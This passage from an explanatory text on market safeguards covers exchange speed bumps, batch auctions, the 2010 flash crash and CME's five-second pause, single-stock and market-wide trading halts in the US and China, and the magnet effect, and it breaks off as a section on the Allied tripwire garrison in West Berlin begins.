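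Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins and decided how many to spend on speed. Arrival times were random. The computer and a student who spent nothing each took 5 seconds on average. A student who spent everything took between half a second and 2 seconds on average, depending on the technology given to the group. The researchers then added delays of different lengths, some fixed and some random. Some delays also applied to the computer, and others exempted it.

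With no delay, the students spent 75 percent of their coins on speed. A fixed symmetric delay left that figure unchanged, and with a random symmetric delay it was 71 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the computer was exempt, spending fell to about 60 percent, whether the delay was fixed or random. Lengthening a fixed asymmetric delay by about 2 seconds lowered spending by another 5 percentage points.

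A short calculation shows why the students kept buying speed. Suppose the technology cuts a group's average arrival time from 5 seconds to 1.25, and two of the three students have spent everything on speed. The third wins 31 percent of the time by doing the same and 10 percent of the time by spending nothing. Speed is therefore worth about 21 coins to that student, slightly more than the 20 it costs in the expensive rounds.

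If the students, but not the computer, are delayed by 3 seconds, the computer fails to cancel within the delay 55 percent of the time. Every student's chance of winning falls to 55 percent of what it was, and speed is worth about 11 coins, enough to justify spending 10 coins on it but not 20. Speed still has value because the fastest student gets the quote whenever the computer fails to cancel in time.

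If the delay applies to the computer too, everyone's arrival moves back by 3 seconds and the odds stay exactly as they were.

The computer's speed never changed in the experiment, but real market makers buy speed too, and an exemption like Alpha's can give them more reason to. Chen and colleagues estimated that fast market makers earned 1.61 cents a share more than slow ones on Alpha, compared with 0.49 cents on CX2. Slow market makers did worse on Alpha than on CX2, since a 1-millisecond warning doesn't help a firm that needs 5 milliseconds. An asymmetric delay may therefore lead firms that pick off quotes to spend less on speed and firms that post quotes to spend more.

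### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing one-at-a-time processing with frequent batch auctions to end the race for speed. The exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. Two messages that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

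In the earlier race for a stale $10.00 bid, the fast firm's order arrives 5 microseconds after the news and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 15. Suppose the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and the news comes 40 milliseconds into an interval. Both messages then reach the exchange almost 60 milliseconds before the auction. When the auction runs, the market maker has already withdrawn the bid, and the fast firm has no one to sell to at $10.00.

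The auction helps the market maker even if its computer has crashed and it never cancels its stale bid. Suppose ten fast firms see the bid, and each wants to sell 1,000 shares that it can buy back at $9.99. On an ordinary exchange, the first to arrive sells at $10.00. In the auction, arriving first gives no advantage, so the firms have to compete on price. A firm that asks for $10.00 loses to one that asks for $9.99, and the market maker pays only $9.99.

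A small race remains at the end of each interval. If the news breaks 10 microseconds before the auction, the fast firm's order arrives in time but the market maker's cancellation does not. This can happen only during 10 microseconds of each 100,000-microsecond interval, so the market maker is exposed to one piece of news in 10,000. The auction does little about larger differences in speed. A person who needs ten seconds to read the news and react will miss about a hundred auctions.

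Longer intervals would shrink the exposure further, but everyone would wait longer to trade. Fricke and Gerig (2015), in a paper for the SEC's economics staff, modeled this trade-off and estimated that the ideal interval for a typical US stock is between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds, depending on how much its price moves, how often it trades and how closely it follows other securities. They describe their inputs as rough estimates. Like IEX's delay, the auction protects only the quotes on the exchange that runs it.

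### The advantages that survive

These cases fit a single comparison. Start the clock when a signal becomes public, such as a trade on another exchange. T is still the defender's reaction time and D the delay, and A is the time the attacker's order takes to reach the exchange. If the defender's correction bypasses the delay, the defender wins when

T < A + D.

If the correction must also wait, D cancels out, and the defender wins only when T < A. On Alpha, a market maker who needs 0.3 milliseconds acts before an order that must wait at least 1 millisecond. In the laboratory, T was random and occasionally very long, so the same kind of delay reduced the attacker's chance of success but did not eliminate it.

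A is therefore measured from the public signal, and an attacker who can predict the signal does not have to wait for it. A firm that correctly forecasts a price fall 2 milliseconds before any exchange shows it can send its order then, which makes A equal to minus 2 milliseconds. Even after a 1-millisecond delay, the order takes effect before the market maker has anything to react to. The pension fund's broker has the same kind of lead when it sends its order to Alpha 1 millisecond early, because it knows about the fund's other trades before anybody else does. A delay helps against a forecast only if it is longer than the forecaster's lead.

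A delay also leaves the number of actions unchanged. A firm that sends orders in 200 companies' shares at once waits 1 millisecond in total, because all the orders wait at the same time. The number of orders does not matter to a market maker whose computer cancels 200 quotes as easily as one, but it matters a great deal if people have to inspect the queue. Twenty minutes may be long enough for the bank's staff to examine ten payments, but not ten thousand.

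A firm can shorten even a random delay by sending many copies of an order. One order on the old Alpha waited 2 milliseconds on average. If a firm had sent ten copies, the quickest would have waited about 1.2 milliseconds on average. Budish and colleagues warned about this for delays that are both random and symmetric, where each extra order gives the firm another chance at a short wait.

Attackers also race one another before they reach the delay. If two firms want the same stale quote and enter a fixed 1-millisecond delay 10 microseconds apart, they leave it 10 microseconds apart, so a shorter cable or a faster chip is still worth buying whenever the market maker might fail to cancel. A random delay reduces this advantage. With waits spread evenly between 1 and 3 milliseconds, the firm that enters 10 microseconds ahead comes out first only about 50.5 percent of the time. Students in Khapko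 and Zoican's experiment nevertheless spent about as much on speed under random delays as under fixed ones.

Finally, traders can avoid Alpha by trading elsewhere, as they can with IEX. Alpha's share of Canadian trading dropped to about 4 percent in the week after the relaunch, and it had recovered only part of the loss by the end of the year.

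## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped nearly 1,000 points and closed down 348. No news that afternoon explained either move. The fall ended during a five-second automatic halt at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). This does not prove that such a short circuit breaker can rescue a very fast market, because other things changed within the same few seconds.

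Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published joint findings on the crash in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of their summary.

### A program that ignored the price

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

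At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of this size.

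Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program like this tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the program tries to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers have appeared.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) used confidential CFTC records of every E-mini trade to classify 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts bought some of the first contracts on offer and built up a position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund company for the few remaining buyers, and the E-mini fell 3 percent in four minutes.

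Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the same accounts traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputes the blame placed on the fund company, whose orders made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. The program was apparently running well below its 9 percent target when prices fell fastest, which weakens the feedback explanation. But much of the volume in those minutes came from high-frequency traders reselling contracts to one another. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings for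 the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, so without it the two groups would have been roughly in balance.

In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, the following year. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that his spoofing caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the market price as his have almost no effect on later prices.

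### The five seconds

CME's safeguard, Stop Logic, is meant for a market with too few buyers. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before completing an E-mini trade, the exchange's computer checks whether the price is within 6 index points of a reference level, and halts trading if it is not.

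Just after 2:45:27, a cascade of orders took the E-mini from 1062 to 1056 within a second. The halt was triggered because the next trade would have been 6.5 points lower, at 1049.50. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the computer matched none of them. It then ran the auction that opens every trading day, which sets a single starting price from all the waiting orders.

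The bank in the earlier example lost another $100,000 while its block took effect. Stop Logic avoids this kind of loss because the exchange tests each trade before completing it, which only the operator of the interface can do.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with the price at 1056.75, barely above the low. It went up and down for about five more seconds. At 2:45:38 it began a climb that lasted, with interruptions, until 3:06, when it reached 1123.75, close to its level at 2:32. Aldrich and colleagues date the full recovery to 2:55.

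### How much of the recovery to credit to the pause

CME Group says the pause let traders supply the orders the market needed and led to the rally. It has an interest in saying so, but the trading records give the claim some support. In the 23 minutes after the halt, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 110,000 contracts, more than before it, but buyers had arrived and also bought more than 110,000. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising.

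Kirilenko and colleagues guess at several reasons these buyers took so long. Some may have been unable to tell a shortage of buyers from real bad news. Others may have already bought heavily earlier in the day, or been unable to offset a new purchase in other markets. A short halt would help with the first problem, since a trader who sees a 5 percent fall and no news after a few seconds has some reason to think the price is wrong. But five seconds is too short for most people to do more than notice, so the first buyers were probably programs, or people already watching with an order ready.

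The halt does not seem to have changed how the fast traders behaved. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency accounts followed much the same trading pattern before and during the crash. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. If the pause helped, it did so by giving other traders time to act.

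Aldrich and colleagues propose a rival explanation, based on late reports of trades in SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a share. From around the start of the crash, off-exchange SPY trades were reported later and later. The rules required reports at least 90 seconds late to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately after those labels appeared. A 90-second-old price was badly out of date, since the E-mini fell 1.7 percent in the last 15 seconds of its decline alone. Traders who could not tell old prices from new ones had good reason to stop trading, and to return once the labels identified the old prices.

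Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary and tenuous, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause. The labels and the halt came too close together for their effects to be separated by timing alone. Both may have mattered. Aldrich and colleagues allow that the halt may have been needed to clear up the delays, which would make it "a necessary but insufficient condition" for the recovery.

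*The Flash Crash*, a third paper with that title, by Menkveld and Yueshen, traces the problem to the links between markets. Normally, when the E-mini is cheaper than the shares it tracks, arbitrage traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares until the prices match. INSEAD Knowledge's article on the study reports that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were the first to fall. Aldrich and colleagues note that the study found large price gaps both before and after the halt. On this account, the seller had been cut off from buyers elsewhere, and a pause in one market could not by itself reconnect them.

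The halt certainly prevented the trade at 1049.50, and probably several more at worse prices. Its effect on the next twenty minutes is much less certain, because nobody can rerun the day without it. There was no news for traders to understand on 6 May. An advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

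### Shares for a penny

The pause covered only the E-mini. While futures prices were recovering, trading in hundreds of individual stocks and funds broke down.

Many market makers had built automatic pauses into their own systems, and the fall in the E-mini set them off at about 2:45. Their staff then had to find out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms quoted wider prices and many withdrew. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Wholesalers, which usually fill the small investors' orders that brokers send them, began passing those orders to the exchanges, where few traders were left to fill them.

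Market makers had to post buy and sell prices at all times, even when they did not want to trade. Firms met this requirement with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. When the real quotes disappeared, ordinary sell orders were filled at the stub prices. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to a source that Aldrich and colleagues quote. Some other shares traded at up to $100,000.

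By about 3:00 most prices were normal again. More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 had sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level. Sales at half the 2:40 price were not canceled, so those sellers bore their losses.

### Halts for single stocks

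Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for ["deep breath mechanisms"](Chilton) that would give fast markets time to recover.

The SEC began with individual stocks. On 10 June 2010 it approved a trial rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 company on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. In September it extended the trial to about 1,000 companies and some funds, and in November it approved rules that ended stub quotes.

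The trial rule reacted to trades that had already happened, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock. Within a week, an erroneous trade in the Washington Post Company at about twice the market price halted its shares. The regulators' staff had already raised the idea of a "limit up/limit down" rule that would prevent such trades, and the exchanges began phasing one in on 8 April 2013.

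Limit Up-Limit Down sets a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares and at certain times of day. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42.

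When the lowest offer to sell the stock falls to $38, the stock enters a "limit state". This ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute halt that binds every other exchange, and then reopens trading with an auction. The same steps apply in reverse at $42. Fifteen seconds is long enough for programs to respond, and five minutes gives people a chance to check what is happening.

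### 24 August 2015

The new system's hardest early test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its shares because traders profit from any gap. If a fund worth $95 sells for $90, a trader can buy it, sell the shares inside it and keep the difference. That morning many shares had not yet opened and others were halted, so traders could not calculate what a fund was worth or sell the shares to protect themselves, and many stopped buying. One of the largest S&P 500 funds traded as much as 26 percent below Friday's close, while the index itself was down only about 5 percent at its worst.

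The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose the $95 fund reopens at $70 with a 5 percent band. Buyers can push it only to $73.50 before trading halts again. If each auction restarts near the last price, the fund needs six more halts, or half an hour, to get back to $95. An auction can move the price further than that, but the exchange that listed most of these funds also limited how far. The exchanges have since changed the rules so that a halt continues, and the permitted auction range widens, until buyers and sellers can be matched.

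Limit Up-Limit Down prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010. Its weakness in 2015 was that it treated each fund and each share separately, although their prices depend on each other. Market-wide halts avoid this problem, but they begin only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, with further steps at 13 and 20 percent. The index did not fall that far in 2015. Market-wide halts may also encourage people to sell before a halt, known as the magnet effect.

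### What price halts miss

In August 2012, a runaway router cost Knight Capital about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. It would have been hard to stop with any rule based on share prices. Knight had a $2 million position limit, but it was not connected. The firm's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached that limit within the first second.

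The trial halts for single stocks were in force at the time, though not in the first 15 minutes of the day. According to the SEC's order against Knight, the firm's router traded 154 stocks, and only 37 moved more than 10 percent. Knight's loss was about 7 percent of the value of the positions it was left with. Limit Up-Limit Down might not have stopped the loss either, because a price that drifts 7 percent over 45 minutes moves less than 1 percent in a typical five minutes, and the band moves with it.

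An exchange's price monitoring cannot easily detect that one firm is buying far more than it intends, but checks at the firm's own gateway can. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to have automatic limits there. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under that rule.

### Cryptocurrency in October 2025

Most cryptocurrency trading runs around the clock on exchanges in many countries, with no common halt. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier in the day to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded, affecting more than 1.6 million traders.

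These closures, called liquidations, are also an automatic safeguard. A trader who deposits $10,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin, and a 10 percent fall wipes out the deposit. The exchange sells the position shortly before that point to avoid a loss of its own. The sale pushes the price down and brings the next trader closer to liquidation. Like the fund company's program in 2010, the exchange sells with little regard for price, and it sells faster as the market falls.

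When the exchanges could not sell positions fast enough, several of them closed profitable traders' positions to cover the losses. Some of those traders were market makers who had bet on a fall to offset purchases elsewhere. Without those bets, they were exposed to falling prices, which gave them a reason to stop buying.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to stay near one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at its own price, so it liquidated customers whose collateral was worth considerably more on other exchanges. It later paid about $283 million in compensation.

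A five-second pause might have stopped some of the worst trades, as it did in the E-mini. But a halt on one exchange alone could have done harm, because the price would have kept falling elsewhere while traders with borrowed money were unable to sell or add to their deposits in time. A common halt would need exchanges in different countries to stop together, and no regulator has authority over all of them. Unlike the 2010 crash, this one also began with real news, and bitcoin recovered only part of its loss over the following days.

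## Market-wide trading halts in the United States and China

A market-wide halt stops trading in every share at once when an index of share prices falls too far in a day. US exchanges adopted these halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987. The flash crash of 2010 led them to revise the rule.

The commission that investigated the 1987 crash noted that markets had in effect halted anyway, in disorder, when buyers reached their limits. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The quotation and most of the rule's history given here come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by US exchanges with advice from several large trading firms.

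### Choosing the thresholds

Under the first rule, a fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In 1988 those falls were about 12 and 19 percent. Share prices then rose faster than the exchanges raised the thresholds, so smaller percentage falls could stop trading. On 27 October 1997 the thresholds were 350 and 550 points, and the Dow reached the lower one at 2:36 p.m. after falling only 4.5 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06. The Dow then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the upper threshold, which closed the market for the day.

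SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff saw little sign that buyers were running out. Many people also suspected that the rule had added to the selling after 3:06, because the second threshold was close and reaching it would end trading for the day. In April 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent.

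Those thresholds were too high to halt trading during the flash crash. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9 percent below the previous day's close. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. and prices hit bottom at about 2:45.

Under the present rule, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. The exchanges introduced this version as a pilot, and it became permanent under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

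### What the 15 minutes are for

A 15-minute halt is 180 times as long as the five-second pause that stopped trading in the E-mini in 2010. "Long halts are designed for humans", Connault (2020) writes for IEX, since a computer does not need 15 minutes to run an auction. The SEC approved the first rule to give buyers and sellers time to come back into balance, and to give everyone a reasonable chance to notice and respond to a large price change.

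In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, an article for MIT's finance and policy center, Kodres adds that back offices need the time too. A futures clearing house, which guarantees that traders pay what they owe one another, can use a halt to check its members' finances and require them to put up more money. This helps even if nobody changes their mind about prices.

The economists Greenwald and Stein made the main theoretical case for halts in 1991. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) summarizes their argument that a sudden wave of selling makes prices so unstable that would-be buyers cannot tell what price they will get, so they stay away just when they are needed.

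Suppose a pension fund thinks a share is worth $50. The screen shows $47, but the price is moving several dollars a minute, and an order sent now might trade at $44 or $52. The fund could set a maximum price, but if bad news arrived, faster traders could sell to it at its stale bid. So it waits, and if other funds wait too, the price keeps falling even though many investors think the shares are cheap.

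A halt that ends in an auction, like the E-mini's in 2010, lets a fund bid $50 and cancel the bid if news arrives before the auction. On 9 March 2020, just before Nasdaq reopened trading in QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, buyers were bidding as much as $205, sellers were asking as little as $187, and about 25,000 shares were ready to trade at around $193.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a selling panic to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A halt can interrupt a run on the stock market, but the prospect of a halt can also start one.

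### The magnet effect

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled the magnet effect, the rush to sell before a halt, in 1994. In his model, investors who would normally spread their trades over time trade sooner when the price nears the threshold because they fear being locked in.

Suppose an investor has to sell $1 million of shares and would get $8,000 more by selling gradually than by selling everything at once. If the market closes for the day before the investor sells, the investor has to wait until the next day and expects to get $40,000 less. Selling at once is then the better choice whenever the chance of a closure is above 20 percent. If the market would stop for only 15 minutes, and the delay would cost $10,000, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. Each investor who sells at once also pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the others more reason to do the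 same.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares feel this pressure more than most. They can normally sell as prices fall to keep their debts covered, but not during a halt. Anyone who buys from them will offer less, because a halt could stop the buyer from reselling.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model a whole market with a circuit breaker. In the model, as prices approach the threshold, they become much more volatile and trading surges, so a halt becomes more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data. According to an earlier version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices overall. Investors as a group tend to lose from it if most of them trade to share risks, and to gain if much of the trading is irrational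 speculation that a halt would interrupt.

Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also derive a magnet effect from theory. They suggest tying halts to volatility instead of a price level, which reduces the effect in their model.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad note that market-wide halts are so rare that most studies had to use price limits on single stocks or futures instead. China had market-wide halts on two days in January 2016.

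### Four trading days in China

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 percent from the previous close in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, the market closed for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the index was down 7 percent for the day. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors traded for less than 15 minutes that day, instead of the usual four hours. Chinese shares lost more than 10 percent over the four days, and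 regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

China's thresholds were close to the ones US exchanges had abandoned in 1998, which amounted to about 4.5 and 7 percent. In both countries, the market reopened only two or three percentage points above the threshold that would close it for the day, and fell to it within half an hour. In the example above, an investor would rush to sell if the chance of closure were more than 20 percent. After a 5 percent fall, with closure 2 points away, many Chinese investors could reasonably have thought the chance was higher. The current US rule leaves 13 points between the first halt and closure.

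In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested for the effect using second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a threshold, the probability of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps, mostly downward, became significantly more likely. In a control period, when the index moved enough to have triggered a halt but the rule was not in force, being near the same level had no significant effect on jumps. As a halt approached, more traders demanded to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly.

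The comparison with a control period makes this better evidence than the two closures alone, but it is still based on four days. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news then, which is debatable. China's central bank set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan on the morning of 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The Shanghai market also fell more than 5 percent on 11 January and more than 6 percent on 26 January, after regulators had suspended the circuit breaker. The rule probably sped up the earlier falls without being their only cause.

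Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. The Chinese case is strong evidence against narrow thresholds with an early closure, but much weaker evidence against halts in general.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current US rule first halted trading on 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and oil prices collapsed, and did so three more times in the next nine days. The falls below are measured from the previous day's close.

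| Date | Halt began | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts worked. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds each time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The main weakness was at the futures exchange, CME, which did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

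The MWCB Working Group argues that the thresholds did not act as a magnet. The index kept falling after each halt but never reached 13 percent, so it seems to have settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This argument does not address the magnet theory, which concerns what happens before a halt.

Three of the four halts also show little about the approach to a threshold, because S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5 percent, their overnight limit, before the market opened on those days. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening. On 9 March, Connault found, the S&P 500 fund SPY was already down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m. The official index opened down only 3.6 percent because it uses the previous day's price for any company that has not yet traded, and it took more than four minutes to catch up as companies opened one after another.

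Kodres noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, and thought the magnet effect was at work. On 9 March, some of that apparent fall was only the index catching up. The halt on 18 March is a better test because it followed two hours of falling prices. For most types of stock, traders were offering about as many shares at the best prices in the five minutes before that halt as they had in January. This does not rule out a magnet effect, because in China the effect appeared in demand while the supply of orders did not change. On 11 March the index fell 6.1 percent and turned back before it reached the threshold.

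The World Federation of Exchanges studied trades and quotes around the four halts. According to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022), the federation found that returns stabilized on average after trading resumed, and that trading costs and selling pressure fell. It also found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so like the Working Group it has an interest in the result.

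*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. It finds less favorable effects at first, with volatility and bid-ask spreads rising immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The two studies may disagree about trading costs because they measure different periods after the reopening. The purchases of the hardest-hit stocks fit Greenwald and Stein's argument that a halt brings back buyers who had been waiting.

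Neither study can observe what would have happened without the halts. A market-wide halt stops every US share at once, so researchers have to compare with other days or other markets, which differ in more than the absence of a halt. Volatility that settles after a halt might have settled anyway, since the first minutes of trading are often the most volatile of the day.

European exchanges have no market-wide halts and instead briefly pause trading in individual shares. London paused trading in FTSE 100 companies 154 times from 9 to 12 March 2020, more than in all of 2019. According to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, London's main index fell 10.9 percent on 12 March and Milan's fell 17 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the S&P 500. The gap between London and the S&P 500 is too small to be strong evidence that market-wide halts limit losses,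 and Italy had a much worse outbreak at the time.

Unlike the flash crash, the falls in March 2020 began with real and very bad news. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen asked whether the market had to be stopped so often during such a shock. The index fell further after reopening, but this does not show that the halts failed, because a halt cannot change the news. The halts gave people time to take in the news and let exchanges gather orders for an auction, but each one also kept anyone from selling for 15 minutes.

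The exchanges made few changes afterwards. CME now reopens its index futures five minutes before shares resume trading, so that investors have a price to go by.

### Trading through the night

After President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6 percent on 4 April 2025, short of the 7 percent threshold for a trading halt. Indonesia's exchange halted trading on 18 March and again on 8 April 2025. It had raised its first threshold from 5 to 8 percent before the market opened on 8 April, but prices opened about 9 percent lower and triggered the halt immediately.

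US exchanges are about to add trading hours that the market-wide halt rule does not cover. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on the night of Sunday 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). The new session will run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time. The rule begins tracking the S&P 500 at 9:30 a.m., so a 10 percent fall at midnight would not trigger a halt.

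Each stock will have a price band at night instead. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the band depends on two prices, the 4 p.m. close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. It runs from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and falls to $96 by 7:45 p.m. on evening news, it can trade overnight between $76.80 and $120. The second price keeps the band from relying only on a close that the news has made outdated.

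At night, reaching the edge of the band does not automatically pause trading, though it can during the day. Trades can continue inside the band, but the stock's main exchange may decide to halt it until the night session ends, when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be available. The band works at a computer's speed, but a halt depends on how quickly exchange staff notice a problem overnight. Nasdaq will have a team on duty to watch for problems, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

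The night bands end at 4 a.m., and the daytime bands start at 9:30. The exchanges left this gap deliberately, because companies often publish their results in the early morning and a band based on the previous day's prices could stop shares from adjusting to the news. Nasdaq rejects orders in every session if they are priced far from the best quote, but only on its own exchange.

CME does not let index futures move more than 7 percent overnight. Once futures reach that limit, investors can no longer use them to hedge, even though individual shares can still fall much further. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal from a trading firm, recommends coordinating halts in shares and futures outside normal hours to keep their prices from diverging. The exchanges plan to revise their overnight price bands using data from the first months of night trading. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose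 Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* gives 2027 as the expected date for the new version, with bands that move with the price.

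## The Allied garrison in West Berlin

The United States, Britain and France relied on a tripwire in West Berlin because they had no equivalent of a trading halt, which stops a process partway through. For much of the Cold War, they kept about 12,000 soldiers in the city, about 7,000 of them American. West Berlin had more than two million inhabitants and lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, where the Soviet Union stationed some 20 divisions. The garrison could not have stopped a Soviet attack or slowed it much, and reinforcements would have had to fight their way across East Germany.

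The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the garrison deterred an attack because the deaths of its soldiers would commit their countries to war, and this became the standard argument for tripwire forces. Later research has questioned whether soldiers' deaths do commit a country to war, and whether Moscow ever wanted to take the city by force.

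### What 7,000 soldiers could do

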